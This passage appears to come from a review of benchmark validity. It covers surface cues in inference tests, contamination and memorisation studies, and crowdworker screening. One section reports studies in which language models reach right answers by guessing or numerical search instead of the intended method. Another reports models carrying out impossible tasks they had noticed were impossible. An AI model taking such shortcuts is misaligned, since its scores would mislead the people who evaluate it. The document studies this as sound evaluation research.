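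*HypoNLI* (2020) uses a stricter split. It keeps only items on which the cues point strongly to one label, and calls an item easy if that label is right and hard if it is wrong. According to the paper, an unbiased model should do about equally well on both groups, but this is true only if the groups are otherwise equally difficult.

Deleting the Easy items does not repair a benchmark. If an auditor removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will mostly appear in items with the other two labels, so its presence becomes a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

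### What a part-input test can't show

A classifier that isn't given the premise has to rely on cues, but a model given both sentences can solve the same items without them. In the pair about the dogs in the field, the classifier can answer correctly because "animals" and "outdoors" are typical of implied sentences. A model given both sentences can also answer correctly by using the facts that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. The answer is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the model used the cue. A high part-input score is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much any particular model depends on the cue.

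Testing a classifier on the hypothesis alone can also miss shortcuts that depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. In SNLI, for example, 8.8% of the implied hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't show that a model given the full input does any better. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark meant to be difficult for models, a version of the language model RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The version that also saw the premise scored 43.3% and 43.0%, gains of only 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

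### Items on which the cue misleads

Test items on which the cue and the right answer disagree give more direct evidence of what a model uses. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise implies a hypothesis. These invented pairs show how each rule goes wrong:

- The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".
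- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The nurse behind the guard smiled" does not imply "The guard smiled".
- The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase within the premise. "If the shop closed, the baker left" does not imply "The shop closed".

All three rules often work on ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues report that models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS, and they conclude that the models had probably adopted the rules. The direction of the errors also matters, because a model that follows the rules should keep answering that the premise implies the hypothesis, while one that simply cannot handle HANS sentences should make mistakes in both directions.

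Another approach is to change items so that they no longer have a sensible answer. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes such a test on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a model has to decide what a pronoun refers to. If a tree falls on a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof. A model could also choose the roof because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa altered sentences that made no sense. It still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had scored above 80% on the real items in some tests, so word associations could explain part of its success but probably not all.

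BERT and the three models in the SNLI table learned the task from large numbers of labelled pairs from the same benchmark, which gave them ample opportunity to learn its cues. Current language models learn mainly from general text, so an examiner can't assume that they share the older models' rules or scores. A later test of natural language inference, which Ananya also describes, suggests that wording still mattered in 2024. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues took items that six language models had answered correctly and reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning. The models changed as many as 58% of their decisions on benchmarks they had not trained on. This shows that the models were sensitive to wording, but it doesn't identify a cue they relied on.

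### Predicting the answers to newer benchmarks

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, repeated the audit on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, covering subjects from law to moral judgement. They extracted simple features from the full text of each question, such as its words, word pairs and readability, and trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from them. They trained the classifier on some items, chose the best settings using others and tested it on the rest.

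Benchmarks with more answer options are harder to guess, so they measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance).

On yes/no questions with equally common answers, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. With the word-based features, it was consistently above 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

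Pacchiardi and colleagues then checked whether 44 language models did better on the items that the classifier had predicted correctly. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer seemed to, but the difference was small, and it was not significant at the 5% level for any of the 11 developers after correction for the number of tests. The researchers concede that the predictable items may just be easier, but they doubt this because only some developers' models showed the pattern. However, most developers had only two models in the comparison, which is too few to rule the pattern out.

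The classifier learned its cues from labelled items of each benchmark. A language model that never trained on those items would have to learn the same cues elsewhere. The audit is therefore strong evidence that nearly half of these benchmarks contain cues, but only weak evidence that language models exploit them.

### Right answers to hard science problems

Current models write out their solutions, so an auditor can also read how a model reached its answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count a solution as "hacked" if the model replaced an essential step that the problem was meant to test with something like a guess or a numerical search.

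In one example, the model had to identify a thallium salt from data that included a metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fit. It did not calculate the metal content of two rival salts (87% and 77%), which would have ruled them out. The answer was right, but the same method would give a wrong answer whenever the first salt recalled is not the only one that fits.

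Another of their examples is less convincing. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. A match proves the answer is correct because a whole number has only one prime factorisation, although Ren and colleagues object that it shows only that the candidates fit. The method would also work on other problems of this kind, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, though it may not be what the problem was meant to test. Some of the flagged solutions may therefore be reliable.

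The researchers used a panel of language models to flag hacked solutions. The table shows five of the 11 models whose solutions they examined, on competition problems and on problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
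| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The share of correct answers that the panel flagged ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%. Excluding the flagged answers moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. Newer models are not always better, as Claude Opus 4.8 had more of its solutions flagged and fewer correct answers than Opus 4.7.

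These figures depend on a rather inaccurate detector. On 300 solutions, each also judged by one expert, the panel missed 39% of the hacked ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but whether the rates are too low depends on how common hacked solutions are. At these error rates, the panel would flag about 21% of a model's solutions if only 10% were hacked, and it would underestimate the hacked share only if that share were above roughly 30%. However, the sample contained an unusually large number of suspicious solutions, so the false alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary use. When the researchers used the experts' labels to correct the results of an earlier version of the detector, the estimates rose in all three subjects.

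### Invalid routes are more common on hard problems

Ren and colleagues found that flagged solutions became more common as problems got harder, the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts worked mainly on easy items. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to HLE problems. Across the strongest current models, one from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

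These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, which are more common on hard problems. But the pattern also holds for right answers. The models got 89.1% of the textbook problems right, so even if every flagged solution there reached the right answer, the panel flagged at most 2.5% of the right answers. On the harder problems, it flagged at least 8.2% of each model's right answers. The panel rarely flagged anything on the textbook problems, so it is unlikely to be flagging everything.

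A language model may therefore use shortcuts mainly on hard problems rather than easy ones, as some models did in Helff and colleagues' train experiment. In the Alibaba study, weaker models were more likely to use shortcuts on problems that they couldn't solve properly.

Factors other than difficulty also affect how often solutions are flagged. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics set that is also among the hardest. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than formulas.

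A solver that can guess and check answers may pass the hard gold items an examiner adds to catch shortcuts. The remedy is to use hard items whose answers are difficult to find this way, or at least no easier to find than those of the unlabelled items. If guessing and checking works equally well on the unlabelled items, and the examiner only needs correct answers, the solver's method may not matter.

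Ren and colleagues also tried instructions that discouraged invalid methods and allowed the models to give up. The strictest version lowered accuracy on the hard problems from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of them. The share of answers that were right and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy came from flagged solutions. On competition mathematics, a milder version raised the share of right and unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models sometimes use an invalid method even when they could have solved the problem properly.

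### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The person has to drive, because the car must be there, but most language models answered that they should walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models in one test answered correctly every time. The question is easy for people, but the short distance is a cue that conflicts with the correct answer, since people usually walk short distances.

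Li and colleagues point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" either because it has inferred that the car has to be at the car wash or because it tends to recommend driving. To separate the two, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models favoured walking. For comparison, they did the same with trips to a coffee shop, where the choice should depend on distance. A model that takes into account the need to bring the car to the car wash should favour driving there at every distance.

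None of the seven models did. Their preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way for both errands, and was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B did answer "drive" at 100 metres, but its preference also changed with distance, and its answer was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and so reverses the right answer. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A model that always picks the cautious option gets every original question right and every edited one wrong, for an average of 50%.

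| Solver | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% |

All ten models tested did better on the original questions than on the edited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the original questions but fourth by average score. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used their answers to choose the questions. The models still did worst on questions like the car wash problem, in which some object must be at the destination. They answered 73% of these correctly, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement.

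In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report much worse results on 1,145 impossible tasks with distracting numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and the worst did so in 8.8%. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the tasks and kept those that a strong model failed, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions.

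In many of the failures, the model had the relevant knowledge. Some models noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked four of them the underlying question without the distracting task, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. So a failure on a cue-conflicting item doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

The two studies had different results on how easily changing the prompt can fix this. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether the task is possible helped a lot. But all their tasks are impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task impossible would also improve. Li and colleagues tried 12 combinations of prompt and model on their paired questions, and only one gave a reliable improvement, of about two percentage points in average accuracy.

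### Looking inside the network

All these audits infer a model's method from its answers or written solutions. Researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes internally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried this on a task where they knew which of two models had learned the intended method.

The task was to turn an English request into a database query. The request never uses the exact names in the database. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" refers to a column called "website" in a table called "backup". The intended solution is to read the right names from a description of the database. Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one with these descriptions and one without, so the second had to learn which names usually go with which words.

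The second copy still got 93.5% of the names right on new items, compared with 99.1% for the first. To look for the intended method, the researchers changed one name in the description and checked whether the model's preferred answer shifted, whether copying the internal values from the unchanged version into a single layer of the network undid most of the shift, and whether the same layer worked for other items. The first copy passed all three checks on 76 of 100 items and the second on 59.

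This kind of test can show where in a network a piece of information affects the answer, which an accuracy score cannot. But a model trained without descriptions passed on 59% of the items, so passing is weak evidence that a model uses the intended method. Ordinary testing also separated the two copies better than Habibi and colleagues suggest. When they counted only completely correct queries, the first copy scored 94.0% and the second 72.1%, a larger gap than the internal checks gave. When they included the descriptions that the second copy had never learned to use in its input, its score fell to 10.4%.

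## Studies of contamination: memorised answers

A memorised answer works only for one item and perhaps its near copies, so new items of the same difficulty expose memorisation. They may not expose reliance on a surface cue, such as a telltale word, because the cue also works on new items whose writers have the same habits.

The drop in score on new items can be much smaller than the share of items memorised. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old items and always gets those right, and gets a share a of all other items right. Then

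accuracy on old items = m + (1 − m)·a and accuracy on new items = a,

so

m = (old − new) / (1 − new).

By this estimate, a model that scores 90% on old items and 80% on new ones has memorised half of the old items. Its score is only 10 points lower on the new items because it could have solved most of the memorised items anyway. The formula assumes that the new items are as hard as the old ones and that the memorised items are typical of the test.

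### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data end. If a website has published similar problems for years, researchers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after that date. They don't need access to the training data, which most developers keep secret.

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. They used problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests and rates each problem by how contestants did on it. GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem, and Codeforces ran the program on that problem's tests. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

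| Difficulty for people (Codeforces rating) | Solved, up to September 2021 | Solved, from October 2021 | Implied share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800–1100) | 81.4% | 11.7% | 79% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 43.7% | 0% | 44% |
| Hard (1700–2400) | 11.4% | 0% | 11% |

Memorisation is the obvious explanation for such a large drop, but newer problems could also be harder. Codeforces rates problems relative to its contestants, so if contestants have improved, a problem rated 800 in 2023 may be harder than one rated 800 in 2012. This would probably cause a gradual decline, whereas GPT-4's results fell sharply around the cutoff.

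Results from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with training data up to April 2023, strengthen the evidence for memorisation. On easy problems from before September 2021, GPT-4's cutoff, it did slightly worse than GPT-4, but it did better on those published between the two cutoffs. Both models did poorly on problems from after April 2023. If scores fell only because newer problems were harder, the decline should have started at the same publication date for both models.

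On newer Codeforces problems, GPT-4's programs also tended to fail earlier in testing. The first test usually matches the example printed in the problem. About half of the failed programs for 2010 problems failed this test, compared with about nine in ten for problems from 2022 and 2023. So for most of the newer problems, GPT-4's program didn't produce the answer shown in the problem.

Old problems can also give a misleading ranking of models. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73% and DeepSeek-Coder, a smaller model specialised in programming, solved 23%. On later easy problems, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder solved 12.5%. The second comparison may favour DeepSeek-Coder, which came out in late 2023 and could have been trained on some of the later problems. It solved 33% of problems from before March 2023 and 9% of those that came afterwards.

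These models are old, so their scores don't measure how well current models program. The method still works for any model with a known training cutoff, as long as enough problems have been published since then.

### Whether popular problems are easier for a model

If a model memorises problems, it should do better on those that appear more often online, but only if they appeared before its cutoff. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested this by counting how often each problem's name or number occurs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then fitted the equation

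log odds of passing a test = b₀ + b₁·difficulty + b₂·log(mentions)

with separate coefficients for problems from before and after the cutoff.

On Codeforces, each unit increase in log(mentions) multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 1.045 for problems released before the training cutoff and by 1.000 for those released after it. The second estimate has a 95% interval of 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes 1.045, so the smaller number of new problems doesn't alone explain why the association disappeared. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty rating misses, the association should have continued after the cutoff.

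The effect is small, however. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 2.7 times as many mentions would have a 51% chance of passing instead of 50%. Contamination could still have been substantial, because Codeforces publishes contestants' solutions after each contest. A problem that nobody mentions on GitHub could therefore be in the training data along with many solutions.

The association was much stronger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The odds ratio before the cutoff was 1.478, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Each answer is usually a single number, and the researchers asked for it without letting the model run a program, so the model may have had few ways other than memory to get the harder problems right. It solved none of the 73 problems from after the cutoff.

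Two more direct checks for memorisation did not support this explanation. Roberts and colleagues asked the models to give a problem's title from its number, and the problem's popularity made no difference to their accuracy. When the models had to name a problem's topic tags, they did worse on popular problems. The researchers suggest this is because people copy problems around the web without their tags. GPT-4's developer acknowledges that the model's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff date, which would make the difference between old and new problems look smaller than it is.

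### Newly written twins of old tests

Most benchmarks are released all at once, so researchers can't divide the items by date. They can instead write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible. If the two tests are equally difficult, the difference between a model's scores on them estimates the effect of memorisation.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues tested whether models had memorised answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They had people write over a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the share of problems people solved, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Models' accuracy was up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and some model families did worse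 on them at almost every model size. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation, but this explained only about a third of the variation in how models ranked by size of drop.

A model can show only a small drop even if it has memorised many of the old problems. By the formula above, a model that scores 95% on GSM8K and 94% on GSM1k could have memorised a sixth of GSM8K's problems. But a small drop does mean that the old score is a good guide to how well the model will do on new problems of this kind, as it was for the strongest models.

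*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then automatically generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, especially when the numbers changed. The scores of some models, including GPT-4o, hardly changed.

In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object that most of these drops are too small to distinguish from chance. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of the 100 original problems will score between 84% and 96% about 95% of the time. They also point out that the new versions may contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

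Nearly all the models' scores fell, which is still suggestive. But the models were all tested on the same 100 problems, so anything unusual about those problems would affect every score, and 25 drops are much weaker evidence than 25 separate experiments would be. The GSM1k study is better designed to detect memorisation, because its matched test set is larger and its writers checked the difficulty on people.

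### Putting the test into the training data

Cutoff and twin studies infer contamination from scores. Researchers can measure its effect directly by adding test items to the training data and comparing the resulting model with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Models trained with up to ten copies scored about as badly as those trained with none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

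The researchers then tested the models on twins that changed either the wording or the numbers of the original problem, but not both. Accuracy fell to practically zero on both kinds, even for models that had seen the test 316 times. The drop on reworded problems is striking because the memorised answers were still correct for these near copies. The result supports the use of twins, since they exposed memorisation where the researchers knew it was present.

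These thresholds are hard to apply to larger models. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads), so 100 copies make up about 2% of the training data for the largest model tested and 20% for the smallest. A leaked test would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training data, but larger models also memorise more easily. The small models couldn't solve MATH problems at all without contamination, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can partly solve an item and partly remember it.

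A single copy of the benchmark in the training data made the models noticeably better at predicting the text of the test solutions, but they still couldn't produce the right answers, so their scores did not rise. Finding a benchmark in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model's score was inflated.

### Why long solutions are harder to recall

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to remember one letter. To solve a MATH problem from memory, these models had to reproduce a whole solution, and one wrong token could throw them off. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a measure of surprise, L_t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token at position t. The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is

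P(T) = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)), where L_t ≈ E + A·t^(−α).

The second term shrinks as the solution goes on, because each correct token makes the next one easier to recall. E is the surprise that remains however far the model gets. If E is 0.01 and the second term is negligible, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the surprise shrinks so fast that its sum stays finite, and the model can recall solutions of any length. If α is 1 or less, the chance of recalling a whole solution still falls towards zero as solutions get longer, though more slowly than with a positive E.

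The formula applies when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Solution length then made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

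### Correcting a contaminated score

A developer who knows that a test has leaked may still want to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data and record which ones. They can then compare how the model responds to those items with how it responds to items it was not trained on.

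The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters each. The models were trained the same way, except that one model's data included items from several benchmarks, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. The other model provides the score to expect without contamination. The researchers built many simulated tests of 500 items, with 30% of the items contaminated.

Their best overall correction uses two estimates for each item: c, the probability that it is contaminated, and p, the probability that the model would have got it right without contamination. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all items of

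c·p + (1 − c)·y.

Clearly clean items keep their real results, and clearly contaminated items get the predicted ones. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

| Contaminated items | No correction | Dropping suspect items | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
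| Easy for the clean model, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium for the clean model, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard for the clean model, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is heavy and unrelated to difficulty. When the contaminated items are mostly hard, dropping them leaves a test that is too easy, so the estimate remains much too high. The combined correction only halves the error. When the contaminated items are easy, both corrections make an almost accurate score less accurate. A developer would need to know which kinds of item had leaked before choosing a method.

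About ten inserted items are enough to calibrate a simple estimate of c, but a useful estimate of p takes several hundred. The method works only if the developer cooperates, and the experiment covers only exact copies. Light contamination is hard to detect. On MMLU items that the model had been trained on once, the best of the simple detectors scored 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On items it had been trained on at least 64 times, the same detector was almost perfect.

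Other detectors can fail even when contamination raises the score a lot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most of the detectors they tried did little better than guessing on contaminated reasoning models. A negative result from a detector therefore doesn't prove that a test is clean.

### Whether contamination favours easy items

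If easy items leak more often than hard ones, a model could pass the easy part of a test from memory and fail the rest. Esposito and Zhang (2026) assert in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy items usually do leak more often. They argue that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write hard items in controlled settings and distribute them less widely. They conclude that the hard items provide most of a benchmark's remaining information.

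They give no data for this step, and their mathematical model doesn't supply it either. The model sets an item's power to distinguish between systems equal to

φ(difficulty − capability)·(1 − exposure),

where φ is largest when an item's difficulty matches the capability of the best systems. Difficulty and exposure are separate inputs, and nothing in the formula makes easy items more exposed.

The argument is plausible for items that circulate one at a time, such as school exercises. It is much weaker for a published benchmark, because a single leaked file contains the easy and hard items together. Contest problems also appear online with their solutions, whatever their difficulty. Testing the claim would require counting how often items of each difficulty appear in training data. Roberts and colleagues collected difficulty ratings and GitHub mentions, but used them as separate predictors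 of success.

Their results do offer some indirect support. Difficulty affected GPT-4's success more before the cutoff than after it. One unit of difficulty multiplied the odds of passing a test by 0.084 before and by 0.204 after, so the odds fell more on easy problems than on hard ones after the cutoff. But the researchers counted individual tests passed, and a wrong program can pass some tests by luck (for example, by always printing "YES"). This would keep the results on hard problems from falling much further, which could produce the same pattern.

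The figures from Huang and colleagues can support either side. The implied share of memorised problems is 79% for easy problems and 11% for hard ones, so GPT-4 seems to have answered far more of the easy ones from memory. But on problems from after the cutoff, it lost 86% of its success on easy problems and all of it on hard ones, so a right answer to an old hard problem was even weaker evidence of skill than one to an old easy problem.

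GPT-4 may have seen as many hard problems as easy ones but recalled fewer of them, since harder problems often need longer programs. The low share for hard problems therefore doesn't show that fewer of them leaked. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on solution length suggest such an effect. It should be weaker where a hard problem has a short answer that the model can give directly, as on Project Euler.

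Wang and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Their experiments show that memorisation can raise scores on hard items considerably. The table gives the results on AMC, an American school mathematics contest, and on AIME, a harder contest for students who do well in AMC.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.9% → 97.8% | 62.8% → 77.8% | 44.4% → 64.6% |
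| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% → 93.8% | 43.3% → 61.7% | 33.3% → 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.9% → 90.7% | 53.7% → 58.9% | 39.3% → 42.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 77.5% → 78.7% | 29.2% → 30.5% | 21.7% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (without → with test questions) | 63.2% → 74.9% | 23.5% → 32.7% | 24.8% → 31.6% |

The first four rows compare a model before and after the additional training, so part of the gain may be ordinary learning. The last row has a better control because both versions trained on other problems, and only the second also trained on half of the questions in each benchmark. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points mean little.

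The 14B model gained 20 points on AIME 2025 but only 5 on AMC, where it had little room to improve. The extra training still removed a larger share of its errors on AMC (69%) than on AIME 2025 (36%). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had plenty of room to improve on all three tests and gained most on AMC. Whether memorisation helps more on easy or hard items therefore depends partly on how well the model already performed.

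This fits the simulations by Wei and colleagues. The score was off by half a point when the contaminated items were easy for the clean model, but by 29.2 points, out of a possible 30 or so, when they were hard for it. So even if easy items leak more often, leaks distort the score most when the model couldn't otherwise solve the items.

Leaked gold items can mislead an examiner even if they are easy for people, because they may not be easy for the model. GPT-4 solved 81% of the old Codeforces problems that were easy for people, but only 12% of the new ones. An examiner who used the old problems would have overestimated its performance on new easy problems as well as on hard ones.

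### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is harder to measure when the benchmark contains errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, most of them bugs in published software. A model must change the code to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI concluded in a February 2026 audit that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

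The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Problems with faulty tests are likely to be in this group because even a good solution can fail those tests.

Leaked answers tend to raise a model's score and faulty tests tend to lower it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems without memorised fixes, but gains 8 points from memorised fixes and loses 8 points to faulty tests, so it still scores 80%. It would also score 80% on new problems of the same difficulty with sound tests, and an auditor comparing the two scores may conclude that nothing leaked.

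A single item can have both faults. For example, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the bug under another name would fail, so failing is poor evidence of a lack of skill. Passing is evidence that the model remembers the published fix.

An auditor can separate the effect of faulty tests from that of memorisation by first correcting the tests and scoring the same solutions again. Any change in the score is due to the tests, because the solutions haven't changed. The auditor can then compare the corrected score with the score on new problems whose tests have been checked just as carefully. If the two sets of problems are equally difficult, the auditor can attribute the remaining difference to memorisation.

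The scoring program needs checking too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. A model that had memorised every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%, and an auditor could easily have mistaken the other 30% for problems it had failed to memorise.

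## Studies of people, alone and beside models, on the same items

In the example with three kinds of solver, passing the easy test was good evidence about a person because few people used a shortcut and the careless ones failed. The share of each kind of solver was only illustrative. Experiments with crowd workers give some idea of how far a person's success on easy items carries over to hard ones.

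### An easy test, a hard test and a badge

In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label pictures of cattle. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose one of four labels for how many cows there were and how much of them was hidden.

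The workers fell into four groups. One first had to pass an easy qualification test (eight out of ten pictures from the easy task), another first had to pass a hard one (five out of seven from the hard task), a third took no test, and the fourth held the platform's Masters badge, which isn't tied to any particular task. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

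| Screening | Easy task | Hard task | Hard task, predicted from easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 64.5% | |
| Easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% | 70% |
| Hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% | 82% |
| Platform badge | 94.4% | 52.8% | 74% |

The predictions in the last column use the Rasch model's fixed ratio between the odds of a correct answer on easy and hard items, which was 5.8 for the unscreened workers. They are rough because the percentages describe a group's combined labels, not individual workers.

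Workers who passed the easy test labeled the hard pictures more accurately than unscreened workers, by about as much as the model predicts. But their labels were still unreliable, with 28% wrong on the hard task compared with 7% on the easy task.

Workers who passed the hard test did best on both tasks. Morinaga and colleagues had expected each test to work best for its own task, and they suggest that the tests may measure general qualities such as diligence. The hard test is also harder to pass by luck. Flipping a coin for each picture passes the easy test 5.5% of the time, while picking at random among the hard task's five labels passes the hard test about 0.5% of the time.

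The badge holders were the exception. They did better than the easy-test group on the easy task but had the worst result on the hard one, about 12 points below unscreened workers. Morinaga and colleagues conclude that the badge may not be enough for tasks that need specialised knowledge. That would explain why badge holders did no better than other people, but not why they did worse. They may have done worse by chance. Only 26 badge holders worked on the hard task, and the significance test treated the pictures as independent although each worker could label many of them. A few people who misread the instructions could have lowered the group's score.

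The easy task also shows why the mix of answers in a gold set matters. A worker who always answered "no" would have got 81% of the easy pictures right, because most of them showed no membrane, but would have failed the qualification test with five out of ten, because half its correct answers were "yes".

### Good and poor workers on the easiest items

A much larger dataset suggests that very easy items reveal little about a person. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analysed 250,000 answers that 3,000 workers gave to 2,700 questions on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They sorted the workers into nine equal groups by error rate and did the same with the questions. The worst group's error rate was 4 percentage points higher than the best group's on the easiest questions and 50 points higher on the hardest. The gap between the middle group and the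 best was 1 point on the easiest questions and 29 points on the hardest.

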